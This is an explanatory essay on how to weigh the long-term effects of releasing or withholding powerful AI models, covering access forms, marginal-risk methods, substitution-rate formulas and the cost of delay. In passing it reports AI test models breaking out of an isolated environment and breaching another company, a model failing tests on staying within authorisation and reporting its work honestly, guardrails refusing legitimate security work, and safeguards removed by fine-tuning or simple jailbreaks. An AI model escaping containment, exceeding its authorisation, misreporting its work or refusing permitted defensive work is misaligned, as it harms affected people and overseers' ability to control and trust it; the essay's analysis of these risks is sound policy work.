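# How to evaluate releasing powerful AI capabilities over long time horizons

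## What is decided when an AI model is released

An AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. Releasing a model means making it, or one of its capabilities, available to people outside the developer. The developer decides who gets access, in what form, when, and with which safeguards. These are commercial decisions for most software, but for the most powerful AI models they also affect public safety, because a model that helps an engineer find weak points in a hospital's network can also help an intruder find them.

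Some effects of a release show up within days, as people start to use the model. Others come from how competitors and governments respond, and may outlast the model. Evaluating a release over a long time horizon means estimating both kinds of effect, and doing the same for the decision to withhold the model, which also has benefits, drawbacks and lasting effects.

### From internal use to open weights

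The most restrictive option is not to release the model and to let only the developer's own staff use it. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether future models should stay internal, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays reporting by Axios. A model kept internal can still benefit or harm people outside the company. Unreleased models at the two companies have produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and helped with proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems, and the public benefits from those results. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment and breached another company, Hugging Face, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

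A developer can go further and open the model to selected users, such as testers, paying partners, or organisations that need time to strengthen their defences. When Anthropic gave its Mythos model to chosen partners in April 2026, its stated purpose was to allow time for this defensive work.

Hosted public access lets almost anyone use a model while the weights stay on the provider's computers. People reach the model through a website or an API, which lets other programs call it, so the provider can put safeguards between the user and the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the layers for GPT-6 Astra: training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, classifiers that look for abuse, and later detection and disruption of threats that got past them. The provider can also limit how much anyone uses the model, or cut a user off. These controls can fail. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani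 and colleagues, 2025) mentions stolen API keys and notes that fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own data) can override a model's guardrails even where the provider keeps the weights.

A developer that releases open weights gives up those controls. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall the weights once they are public. People can copy and share the file indefinitely, and fine-tuning can remove the model's safeguards at little cost. Licence terms are weak protection. Chinese military users, for example, allegedly adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Open weights also benefit users, who can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model as they like, and rely on a version that no provider can change. Some research, such as studying a model's inner workings, often requires the weights.

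One model can be released in several of these forms at once. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, planned to add paying users and outside programmers within days, and kept its strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. So a developer may have to decide on access to each dangerous capability separately. Widening access in steps is called staged release. OpenAI also did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator.

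### Available and usable

A component of an AI system can be released and still be unusable for some people. Solaiman and colleagues therefore distinguish availability from access. Availability is whether a developer has released a component, such as the weights, code or training data. Access is whether a particular person can use it, which they assess along three axes. Resourcing covers hardware and money. Technical usability covers interfaces, tools and the skill a user needs. Utility is whether the model serves the person's purpose, for instance whether it works well in their language.

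Their figures for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, show how much availability and accessibility can differ. Running it at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost roughly $25,000 each in early 2025, or $200,000 in total before the cost of the servers. At the original precision, and with the longest inputs the model accepts, the chips cost about $300,000. In the same period, people could use several closed models for free through a web page. Llama was therefore much less accessible to someone who wanted to run it at home, even though it was more available. Other companies hosted it for around $5 per million tokens (word fragments) of input, so an ordinary customer would have noticed little difference between open and closed models.

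A cost of $200,000 stops a student but hardly slows a government or a well-funded criminal group. The cost can also fall. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, needed chips worth about $256,000 to run, but smaller models that imitate its reasoning-focused successor, DeepSeek-R1, can run on a personal computer. When a developer releases open weights, it fixes the model's availability that day, but the number of people who can use it may keep growing as hardware gets cheaper and others build tools for it. Solaiman and colleagues conclude that a release decision alone gives too little information to weigh long-term risks and benefits, so an assessor also has to forecast access.

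### Who decides

In the United States, the developer formally makes the release decision. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which companies give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing or preclearance requirements (law firm Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*).

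Releases since the order have gone less smoothly than its text suggests. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that in the eight weeks after the order, Anthropic's frontier models were shut down for 19 days under an export-control order, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was available only to a restricted group for two weeks. The government has not published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair, because companies may legally decline to take part but apparently find it hard to do so.

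Senate negotiators want the federal government to be able to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A California state report of November 2026 recommends an emergency power to halt such models, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Neither proposal is law. Some states already impose narrower duties. California, for example, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. When Özcan and colleagues wrote, there was no common standard for releasing open weights, so one company could freely publish a kind of model that another judged too dangerous to open.

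Developers sometimes delay or withhold models. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

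### Three routes to later effects

The near-term effects of a release come from people using the model, for example to write code, repair flaws or carry out attacks. Long-term effects come from how others respond to the release. Timing only roughly separates the two, since a rival may respond within a week, and that response still counts as a long-term effect if it changes the course of the industry. These responses take three main forms.

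First, a release can influence other actors, above all rival developers. DeepSeek-R1 showed in early 2025 that a cheap open-weight model could perform very well. Solaiman and colleagues describe the competitive pressure that followed and point to two further releases within weeks, Mistral Small 3 from France and Tülu 3 405B from the Allen Institute for AI. The timing suggests a link but doesn't establish one. A few weeks leave little time to plan and train a large model, so R1 probably did not lead to the development of these two. It could have affected when they came out, how their makers presented them, and what those makers built next, though this last effect is harder to trace.

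The second route is through institutions. A new capability can lead governments to write rules, which may stay in force long after the model that prompted them is obsolete. One example is the June 2026 order. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the order seems to be a reaction to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, and CBS News connects it with worries about models that find long-overlooked flaws in crucial systems. De Mooy fears that a process built on White House discretion will become the permanent structure of AI governance. If these accounts of the order's cause are right, even a limited release was enough to prompt it, because the best-known model of this kind had gone only to selected partners. A developer therefore cannot assume that a cautious release will leave institutions unchanged.

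The third is norms, meaning what developers and their customers come to regard as normal practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how a norm spreads. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies take much more interest in the practice. His recent example is outside evaluators who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in the autumn, and an accord between the White House and six companies then recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and the order of events does not show that Anthropic's example led to the accord. The mechanism is plausible, but it can spread risky practices as well as responsible ones, because a company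 that releases a risky model and suffers no visible harm makes the next such release easier to defend.

Withholding a model has effects through the same routes as releasing one. For example, Johnson reports that Anthropic paused in November partly to encourage other companies to call for a wider halt.

### What pre-release tests can and cannot show

Developers test a powerful model before they release it, but the results alone don't settle whether they should. Capability tests show what the model can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a typical finding, that with suitable tools and access the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing each step. Behavioural tests show what a model tends to do when it works on its own. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short in these tests on staying within its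 authorisation and on how it reported its work to users. Testers also attack the safeguards to see whether they hold.

An assessment needs these results. If a model cannot find flaws in serious software, and the testers tried hard enough to make it succeed, its release adds little to the danger of cyberattack. If it can, the developer knows which safeguards to build and may decide to take more time to build them. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber capabilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold.

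Judging a release over the long term means comparing how the world would go with it and without it, and a model's test scores alone don't show the difference. The same model, with the same scores, could do good in one situation and harm in another. Suppose a free model of nearly equal skill has been available to download for months. Determined attackers already have what they need, so a hosted release mostly helps defenders who want a reliable service. The release could be harmful, however, if nothing comparable exists, software companies are slow to repair flaws, and two rivals are waiting to see whether customers will pay for such a tool.

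Better tests would not close this gap, because the missing facts are about what attackers can already get, how fast maintainers repair their software, and what competitors and legislators will do. For the same reason, a model that passes every test might still do lasting damage if its success pushes a rival to release a worse one early.

### A hypothetical model

To see how the estimates fit together, suppose a developer has just trained a model that is very good at finding software flaws. It finds flaws that nobody has reported, and for many of them it can write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break into a system) with little human help. Maintainers could use the model to find and repair flaws early, but attackers could use it to exploit them first. The developer has working safeguards for hosted access and can choose any form of access, from internal use to open weights. It expects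 a rival to reach the same level but does not know when. The model is hypothetical but similar in kind to GPT-6 Astra, and the numbers attached to it are illustrative.

The case is a convenient example because finding a software flaw helps both attackers and defenders. Much then depends on who has the model first and how quickly repairs reach users. The case is also fairly favourable to defenders, because a repaired program stays safe from that particular flaw, whereas nobody can protect people overnight against a newly designed pathogen. Results for the example model should therefore not be applied to biology without a separate argument.

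An assessor first describes what would happen without the release, then estimates the near-term benefits and what would be lost by delaying them. The next steps are value judgments about how far ahead to count effects, how much weight to give the later ones, and whose interests to include. The assessor then estimates the value of being able to reverse the release, works out how long it is worth waiting, and considers whether defenders should have the model before everyone else. The last things to estimate, and the hardest, are other developers' responses and the lasting effects on institutions and norms. The assessor can compare the options and choose among them only after these steps.

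## Comparing release with what would happen without it

The marginal effect of a release is what it changes compared with the world without it. Suppose a criminal group uses the example model to break into a hospital's network. If the group would otherwise have used a rival's model a month later, the release brought the attack forward by a month. If the group had no other way in, the release caused the attack. The same applies to benefits, so a maintainer who could have found a flaw with another tool gains only the time saved.

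The world without the release also keeps changing, because rivals publish models, running costs fall and maintainers repair software. An assessor has to specify which alternative they are comparing the release with. Publishing the example model's weights adds a great deal compared with keeping the model internal, but less compared with offering hosted access, which already gives most people much of the capability.

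### The marginal-risk method

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this comparison. The method is adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how. It was developed for open-weight models, but most of it applies to other forms of release.

The assessor first names the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. "Cyberattack" is too broad, since writing malicious software and finding flaws call for different skills and defences. For the example model, one threat might be a criminal group that looks for unreported flaws in hospital software. The assessor then describes the existing risk, meaning what this group can already do. Attackers have long had automated tools for finding flaws, such as fuzzers,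 which feed a program unusual inputs until it fails. The assessor next describes existing defences, such as layered security and rewards for people who report flaws.

The assessor then estimates how much risk the release adds. If existing tools would serve the group just as well, or existing defences would also stop the new attacks, the release adds little risk. Next, the assessor asks how easily defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the same model, and finally writes down the assumptions and uncertainties behind the estimate.

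Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two threats. They judged that open-weight models added little risk in automated flaw-finding, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, non-experts could then run them on a laptop or phone, and good defences were hard to find. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine the size of the risk. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. Those six could still be right, but they did not show that open models had increased the risk.

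The answers can go out of date quickly. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for software flaws. In October 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had produced working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. This was an experiment, not a crime, but it removes much of the support for the 2024 conclusion.

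The method also covers only part of a release decision. Its inventors point out that it does not weigh the added risk against the added benefits or account for what society loses when a developer withholds a model.

### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model may delay some people by years and others by only a few weeks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this difference mathematically. It compares publishing the weights with controlled access, in which the provider hosts the model or admits only approved users. In the formulas below, "release" means open weights.

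Each group finds an adequate substitute at a random time, with a yearly rate λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means an average wait of six months. A group may have several routes to a substitute, such as stealing weights, buying access through an intermediary, imitating a hosted model or waiting for a rival's release. If the routes are independent, their rates add up. A group with a rate of 0.3 for theft, 0.2 for intermediaries and 0.5 for rival releases has a total rate of 1.0, or an average wait of one year.

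The model assumes that each rate stays constant over time. The chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is then e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. Release gives the group the capability straight away, so the amount it is expected to add by time *t* is

q·e^(−λt)

where *q* measures how useful the capability is to that group.

In a one-year example where *q* is 1 for everyone, well-resourced attackers might have a rate of 1.0, and ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software or the IT staff of a small hospital, a rate of 0.5. Low-skill attackers might have a rate of only 0.05 because they cannot steal weights or run a large model themselves.

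| Group | Yearly rate (λ) | Chance of having a substitute after one year | What release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced attackers | 1.0 | 63% | 0.37 |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.5 | 39% | 0.61 |
| Low-skill attackers | 0.05 | 5% | 0.95 |

Release helps the defenders more than the well-resourced attackers, because most of those attackers would have found a substitute anyway. If the model is equally useful to both groups, this is true over any period as long as the attackers find substitutes at a higher rate than the defenders. Withholding the model in such a case delays the defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop.

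Release can also help attackers more than defenders. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5. After a year, release adds 0.82 to the attackers and 0.22 to the defenders, so the attackers gain nearly four times as much. Attackers who find substitutes faster than defenders can still gain more from release if the capability is five times as useful to them as it is to defenders.

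Restrictions on AI models can hold defenders back. After OpenAI's test models breached Hugging Face, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI help to reconstruct the attack. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that guardrails on American frontier models blocked the request, so the team used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, instead. This is one incident, and nobody has published figures on how often hosted models refuse legitimate security work.

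In the table, low-skill attackers gain almost the whole capability, which is a strong argument for controlled access, but how much this matters depends on the harm they would do with it. Suppose one unit of capability prevents 10 units of harm when defenders have it, and causes 8 when well-resourced attackers have it and 2 when low-skill attackers do. After a year, release prevents about 6.1 units of harm and causes about 4.8. If low-skill attackers would cause 4 units instead of 2, the total caused rises to about 6.7 and release does more harm than good. These harm values are invented, and the calculation leaves out any permanent loss from releasing model weights that nobody can recall, which Commey adds to the harm. For a hosted release, an assessor could use a smaller *q* for the attackers whom the safeguards stop. If safeguards removed four-fifths of the model's usefulness to low-skill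 attackers, they would gain about 0.19 instead of 0.95.

Commey also asks how quickly well-resourced attackers must find substitutes before open weights become the better choice. He holds everything else fixed and assumes that harm rises in proportion to capability. The faster these attackers find substitutes, the less harm controlled access prevents, so faster substitution always strengthens the case for open weights. If controlled access would be better when these attackers could never find a substitute, and open weights would be better when they already had one, the ranking switches at exactly one rate of substitution.

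Sometimes no such threshold exists. If low-skill misuse is severe or the permanent losses are large, controlled access can be better however quickly well-resourced attackers find substitutes. Open weights can be better even when those attackers have no substitute, if wide access brings large enough benefits.

Before spending months estimating the attackers' rate, the assessor can compare the options at the two extremes of that rate. If the same option is better at both, a better estimate will not change the choice. Suppose a hostile government already has a model as good as the example model. Controlled access then does not change that government's capability. It can still be the right choice, but only because it stops other attackers or avoids permanent losses.

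By the formula, release adds 0.14 to the well-resourced attackers and 0.37 to the defenders after two years. After five years, it adds less than 0.01 to the attackers and 0.08 to the defenders, because almost everyone in both groups has a substitute by then. If the rates are anything like these, the extra capability doesn't last, but its effects can, including the systems people broke into and the flaws they repaired in the meantime, and the responses of rivals and governments.

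### How quickly substitutes arrive

Open-weight releases are the easiest substitutes to measure, because they have public dates and anyone can test them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a combined benchmark made for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

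Other measures of general capability give slightly longer lags. Between January and May 2026, the lag averaged four months on a combined index built by Epoch AI, a research group. Mozilla estimated a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. It compared models by how many hours a human expert would need for the tasks they complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

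The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for the example model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on an Epoch AI index of cyber capability. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, which range from novice to expert level. The seven-month figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a long attack by itself. The attack on the main network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about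 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. CAISI, the American government's counterpart, also found that GLM-5.2 matched the cyber capabilities of a closed model about four months older, from February 2026.

Converting these lags directly into rates gives a useful rough guide, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. An average wait of six and a half months corresponds to a rate of about 1.85 per year. At that rate, releasing the example model would add 0.63 after three months but only 0.16 after a year.

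These lags start when a closed model becomes public, and a public model is easier to imitate than one that nobody outside the company can use, so a withheld model may take longer to match. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview is a partial test. About five months after Mythos was announced, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong capabilities for building complete attacks. So restricting Mythos delayed the spread of these capabilities by months rather than years. However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber capability in the same month as Mythos, which makes the effect of the restriction hard to isolate.

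The lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones, possibly because developers train their models on the public questions or similar material. If so, the private benchmarks better indicate how a model would do against unfamiliar software.

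Not everyone has the hardware to run the best open-weight models. By Mozilla's count, the best open model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores 23 points below. People with ordinary computers therefore wait longer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best closed models within about a year. People can also rent access to an open model that somebody else runs, so an assessor should not assume that low-skill attackers have a rate near zero. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Their employer, Anthropic, competes with the model's developer, Zhipu AI, but other testers also found the safeguards weak.

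Finally, a constant rate poorly describes substitutes that arrive all at once. When a company publishes weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. If both groups gain access this way, release adds less for each, but the ratio between the two gains stays the same. With an extra rate of 1.5 for both, the figures from the table fall from 0.37 to 0.08 for the well-resourced attackers and from 0.61 to 0.14 for the defenders. Frequent open-weight releases therefore make any single decision to withhold less harmful to defenders and less of an obstacle to attackers.

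### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI carried out a marginal assessment before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). Since users can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning, the researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, as a hostile user might. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least $1 million worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

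OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its abilities. The researchers then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology, using specialist data and web browsing, and in cybersecurity, using hacking exercises. For comparison, they tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies and o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "high" risk level.

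In biology, the retrained model generally did better than other open-weight models, but it scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. The ordinary version, without browsing, added less, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. In cybersecurity, the retraining made little difference, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could do with open models in biology, but did not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

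This test is stronger than most because it measures what an attacker could get the model to do and compares that with what was already available. However, the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. The other open-weight models could probably have done better with retraining too, so the scores may exaggerate what gpt-oss added. But the researchers' training data was limited and their tools were fairly simple, so a skilled attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did.

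A more serious gap, which Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, is that the assessment compares capability but not ease of use. The larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single high-end chip, whereas DeepSeek-R1, one of the models it was compared with, needs a server full of them. A model that is no better than its rivals but much cheaper to run can greatly expand what people can do if they could not use the rivals at all. Test scores do not measure this effect, which matters most for low-skill attackers and small defenders.

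### Weak points of marginal analysis

Small increases in capability can add up. Suppose every developer considers it safe to publish a model that is up to 5% more capable than the best one already available. After 15 such releases, the best available model could be about twice as capable as at the start, even though no single release looked important. On its own, the marginal method can therefore justify almost any sequence of releases, provided the steps are small enough. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own assessment and recommend looking at the absolute level of risk as well as the increase. A developer could set a limit that applies regardless of what others have released. It could also compare its model with both last month's best model and what was available on a fixed date, such as two years earlier.

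It is also hard to decide what counts as an adequate substitute. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argues that open-weight models have closed the gap, so governments can no longer keep powerful cyber capabilities from malicious users. Tests of GLM-5.3 support this for only some tasks. Irregular, a security company, tested the model on 13 realistic multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). It never completed the other ten, so it is not an adequate substitute for an attacker who needs those.

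In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized during training played a part in about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular reviewed, so the model may do much worse on software it has never seen. Yet it wrote working attacks on Firefox once it had access to the published fixes. GLM-5.3 therefore seems to be a good substitute for the example model for exploiting flaws that someone has already fixed, but a doubtful one for finding new flaws in private software. An assessor should consider each task separately, because an overall score could overstate or understate how well one model can replace another on a particular task.

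The method also requires an estimate of the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an improvement helps attackers compared with defenders. Commey draws on two earlier papers for this. Shevlane and Dafoe listed factors that decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more, including whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders can put a fix in place. Garfinkel and Dafoe studied how the balance changes as both sides invest more. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from automated flaw-finding to be low, assuming that better models would not change the balance dramatically.

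Models that help attackers and defenders equally can make a program less safe at first and much safer as the models improve. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side has the same, independent chance of finding any one of them. A flaw is dangerous if the attackers find it and the defenders don't. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, 9 are dangerous on average. At 50% the number rises to 25, at 90% it falls back to 9, and at 99% it is about 1. An assessor who measured the effect of early, weaker models could wrongly conclude that a stronger one would also make the program less safe.

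The improvement at high discovery rates depends on repairs reaching users in time. If only half of them do, about 50 flaws are dangerous whether each side finds 90% or 99% of the flaws. The attacks on Firefox exploited flaws whose repairs Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. For the example model, the time it takes to deliver a repair may therefore matter more than how many flaws the model can find.

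## Estimating the near-term benefits and the cost of delay

People benefit from a new model when it lets them finish work sooner or do things they could not do before. Delaying the release postpones these benefits unless another model provides them. An assessor who compares the new model with having no AI will therefore overestimate the loss from delay, often several times over.

### Ways to measure a benefit

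The simplest measure is time saved, because researchers can ask people about it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. Hall points out in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that they came from online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it verifying the AI's output. A scientist who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking has just over five left.

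People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers worked about 19% more slowly with AI while believing it had made them faster. Those tools are long out of date, but the gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is a reason to be careful with any survey of hours saved.

Measuring output relies less on people's memories. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, counted merged pull requests (proposed code changes that were accepted into a project) at Microsoft. They studied engineers who used either of two coding agents in the first full week of January 2026, and estimated how much these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on the output of colleagues who never used them. Over about four months,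 the adopters merged 24% more than the estimate (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). Microsoft staff already had older AI coding tools, so this gain is on top of those. The engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, so the adopters might already have been pulling ahead. The researchers repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect, which makes this less likely. They also work for a company that sells one of the agents.

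A count of finished code changes leaves out their quality and the work they create for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. The developers' individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than those gains.

Economists value cheap or free things by their consumer surplus, which is the difference between what something is worth to a person and what they pay for it. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. The median was about $11, so a minority of users accounts for most of the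 value. Multiplying the average by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, growth in the number of users had raised the estimate to $183 billion by July 2026.

These answers are hypothetical, since nobody in the survey had to give up AI. They also leave out effects on other people, such as the patients of a doctor who uses a model, or the victims of someone who misuses one.

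For some systems, an assessor can count injuries and deaths avoided. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. Over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. They were in 841 fewer injury crashes (82%) than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries (95%).

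The comparison leaves out freeways, and Waymo raises the human injury figure to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly three-quarters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million earlier Waymo miles and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, although the rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers (Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)). Neither comparison establishes how passengers would otherwise have travelled, which matters because a ride that replaces a train journey prevents fewer injuries than one that replaces a tired driver's trip home.

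### Calculating the cost of a delay

Suppose the example model is worth $12 billion a year to its users compared with having no AI, and existing models already supply 80% of that value. The new model then adds $2.4 billion a year. In general,

cost of delay = V × (1 − s) × T

where *V* is the yearly value compared with no AI, *s* is the share that existing models supply, and *T* is the length of the delay in years. A six-month delay costs 12 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $1.2 billion. An assessor who forgot about the existing models would put it at $6 billion.

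| Share supplied by existing models | Cost of a six-month delay |
|---|---|
| 0% | $6 billion |
| 50% | $3 billion |
| 80% | $1.2 billion |
| 90% | $0.6 billion |
| 95% | $0.3 billion |

The answer is very sensitive to *s* when existing models are good. If the 80% could be off by 10 points either way, the answer ranges from $0.6 billion to $1.8 billion, even if the $12 billion is exactly right.

The share can also rise during the delay, as rivals release better models. If a full substitute arrives at random, at a rate of 1.85 per year, which corresponds to the recent lag of open-weight models in cybersecurity, the expected cost of the six-month delay falls from $1.2 billion to about $0.8 billion.

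The cost of delay can be concentrated in one use even when existing models supply most of the overall value. Suppose $9 billion of the $12 billion comes from routine code review, where existing models supply 95% of the value, and $3 billion from finding unknown flaws, where they supply only 35%. The overall share is still 80%, but about four-fifths of the cost of delay comes from finding unknown flaws later. The developer could avoid much of this cost by giving early access to the maintainers who do that work. Mozilla, for example, used an unreleased model to fix flaws in Firefox.

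### Evidence on what a better model adds

The $172 billion estimate for American consumers corresponds to *V*, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about giving up every AI tool at once. They found no significant difference in the value reported by users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. This is consistent with a typical user losing little by switching between them, although the survey did not test that directly.

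The export-control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days accidentally created a more direct test. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had been using one of those models, Claude Fable 5. Most fell back on Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. Hua compared changes in their work with changes among 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua estimates that access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect could be zero. The 297 developers opened 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, compared with 4.8 before Fable 5 was released.

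The better model may still have helped. These developers already merged more than 90% of their pull requests within a week, so that rate had little room to rise. They usually approved their own work, and a merge doesn't show how long the work took or how good it was. Hua suspects that people mostly gave the better model tasks that the older one could already do. If so, a stronger model would help mainly with harder work, which developers may take months to start giving it.

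Better models seem to save time on assigned tasks. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks with one of 13 models. Each year of progress in the models cut the time by 8%. At that pace, people limited to models six months behind take about 4% longer over such tasks, a far smaller loss than that from having no AI.

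The 24% gain at Microsoft is larger, probably because engineers there moved from tools that mostly suggested code or answered questions to agents that carry out whole tasks from a command line. The developers in Hua's study, by contrast, kept the same agent and lost one of the models behind it. A release that makes a new way of working possible can therefore have a much higher marginal benefit than one that improves a benchmark score.

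### How long benefits take to arrive

A model can be very useful on the day of its release and still produce little benefit for months. People have to try it first, and they often wait until their colleagues have. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that Microsoft engineers had about three times the odds of trying a new coding agent when more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it, compared with when none did. Some of this may be because similar people work together. Even people who have tried a model may not settle on it. In the three days before the suspension, 82% of the pull requests by Hua's group named Fable 5, but only 27% did in the two weeks after the model came back.

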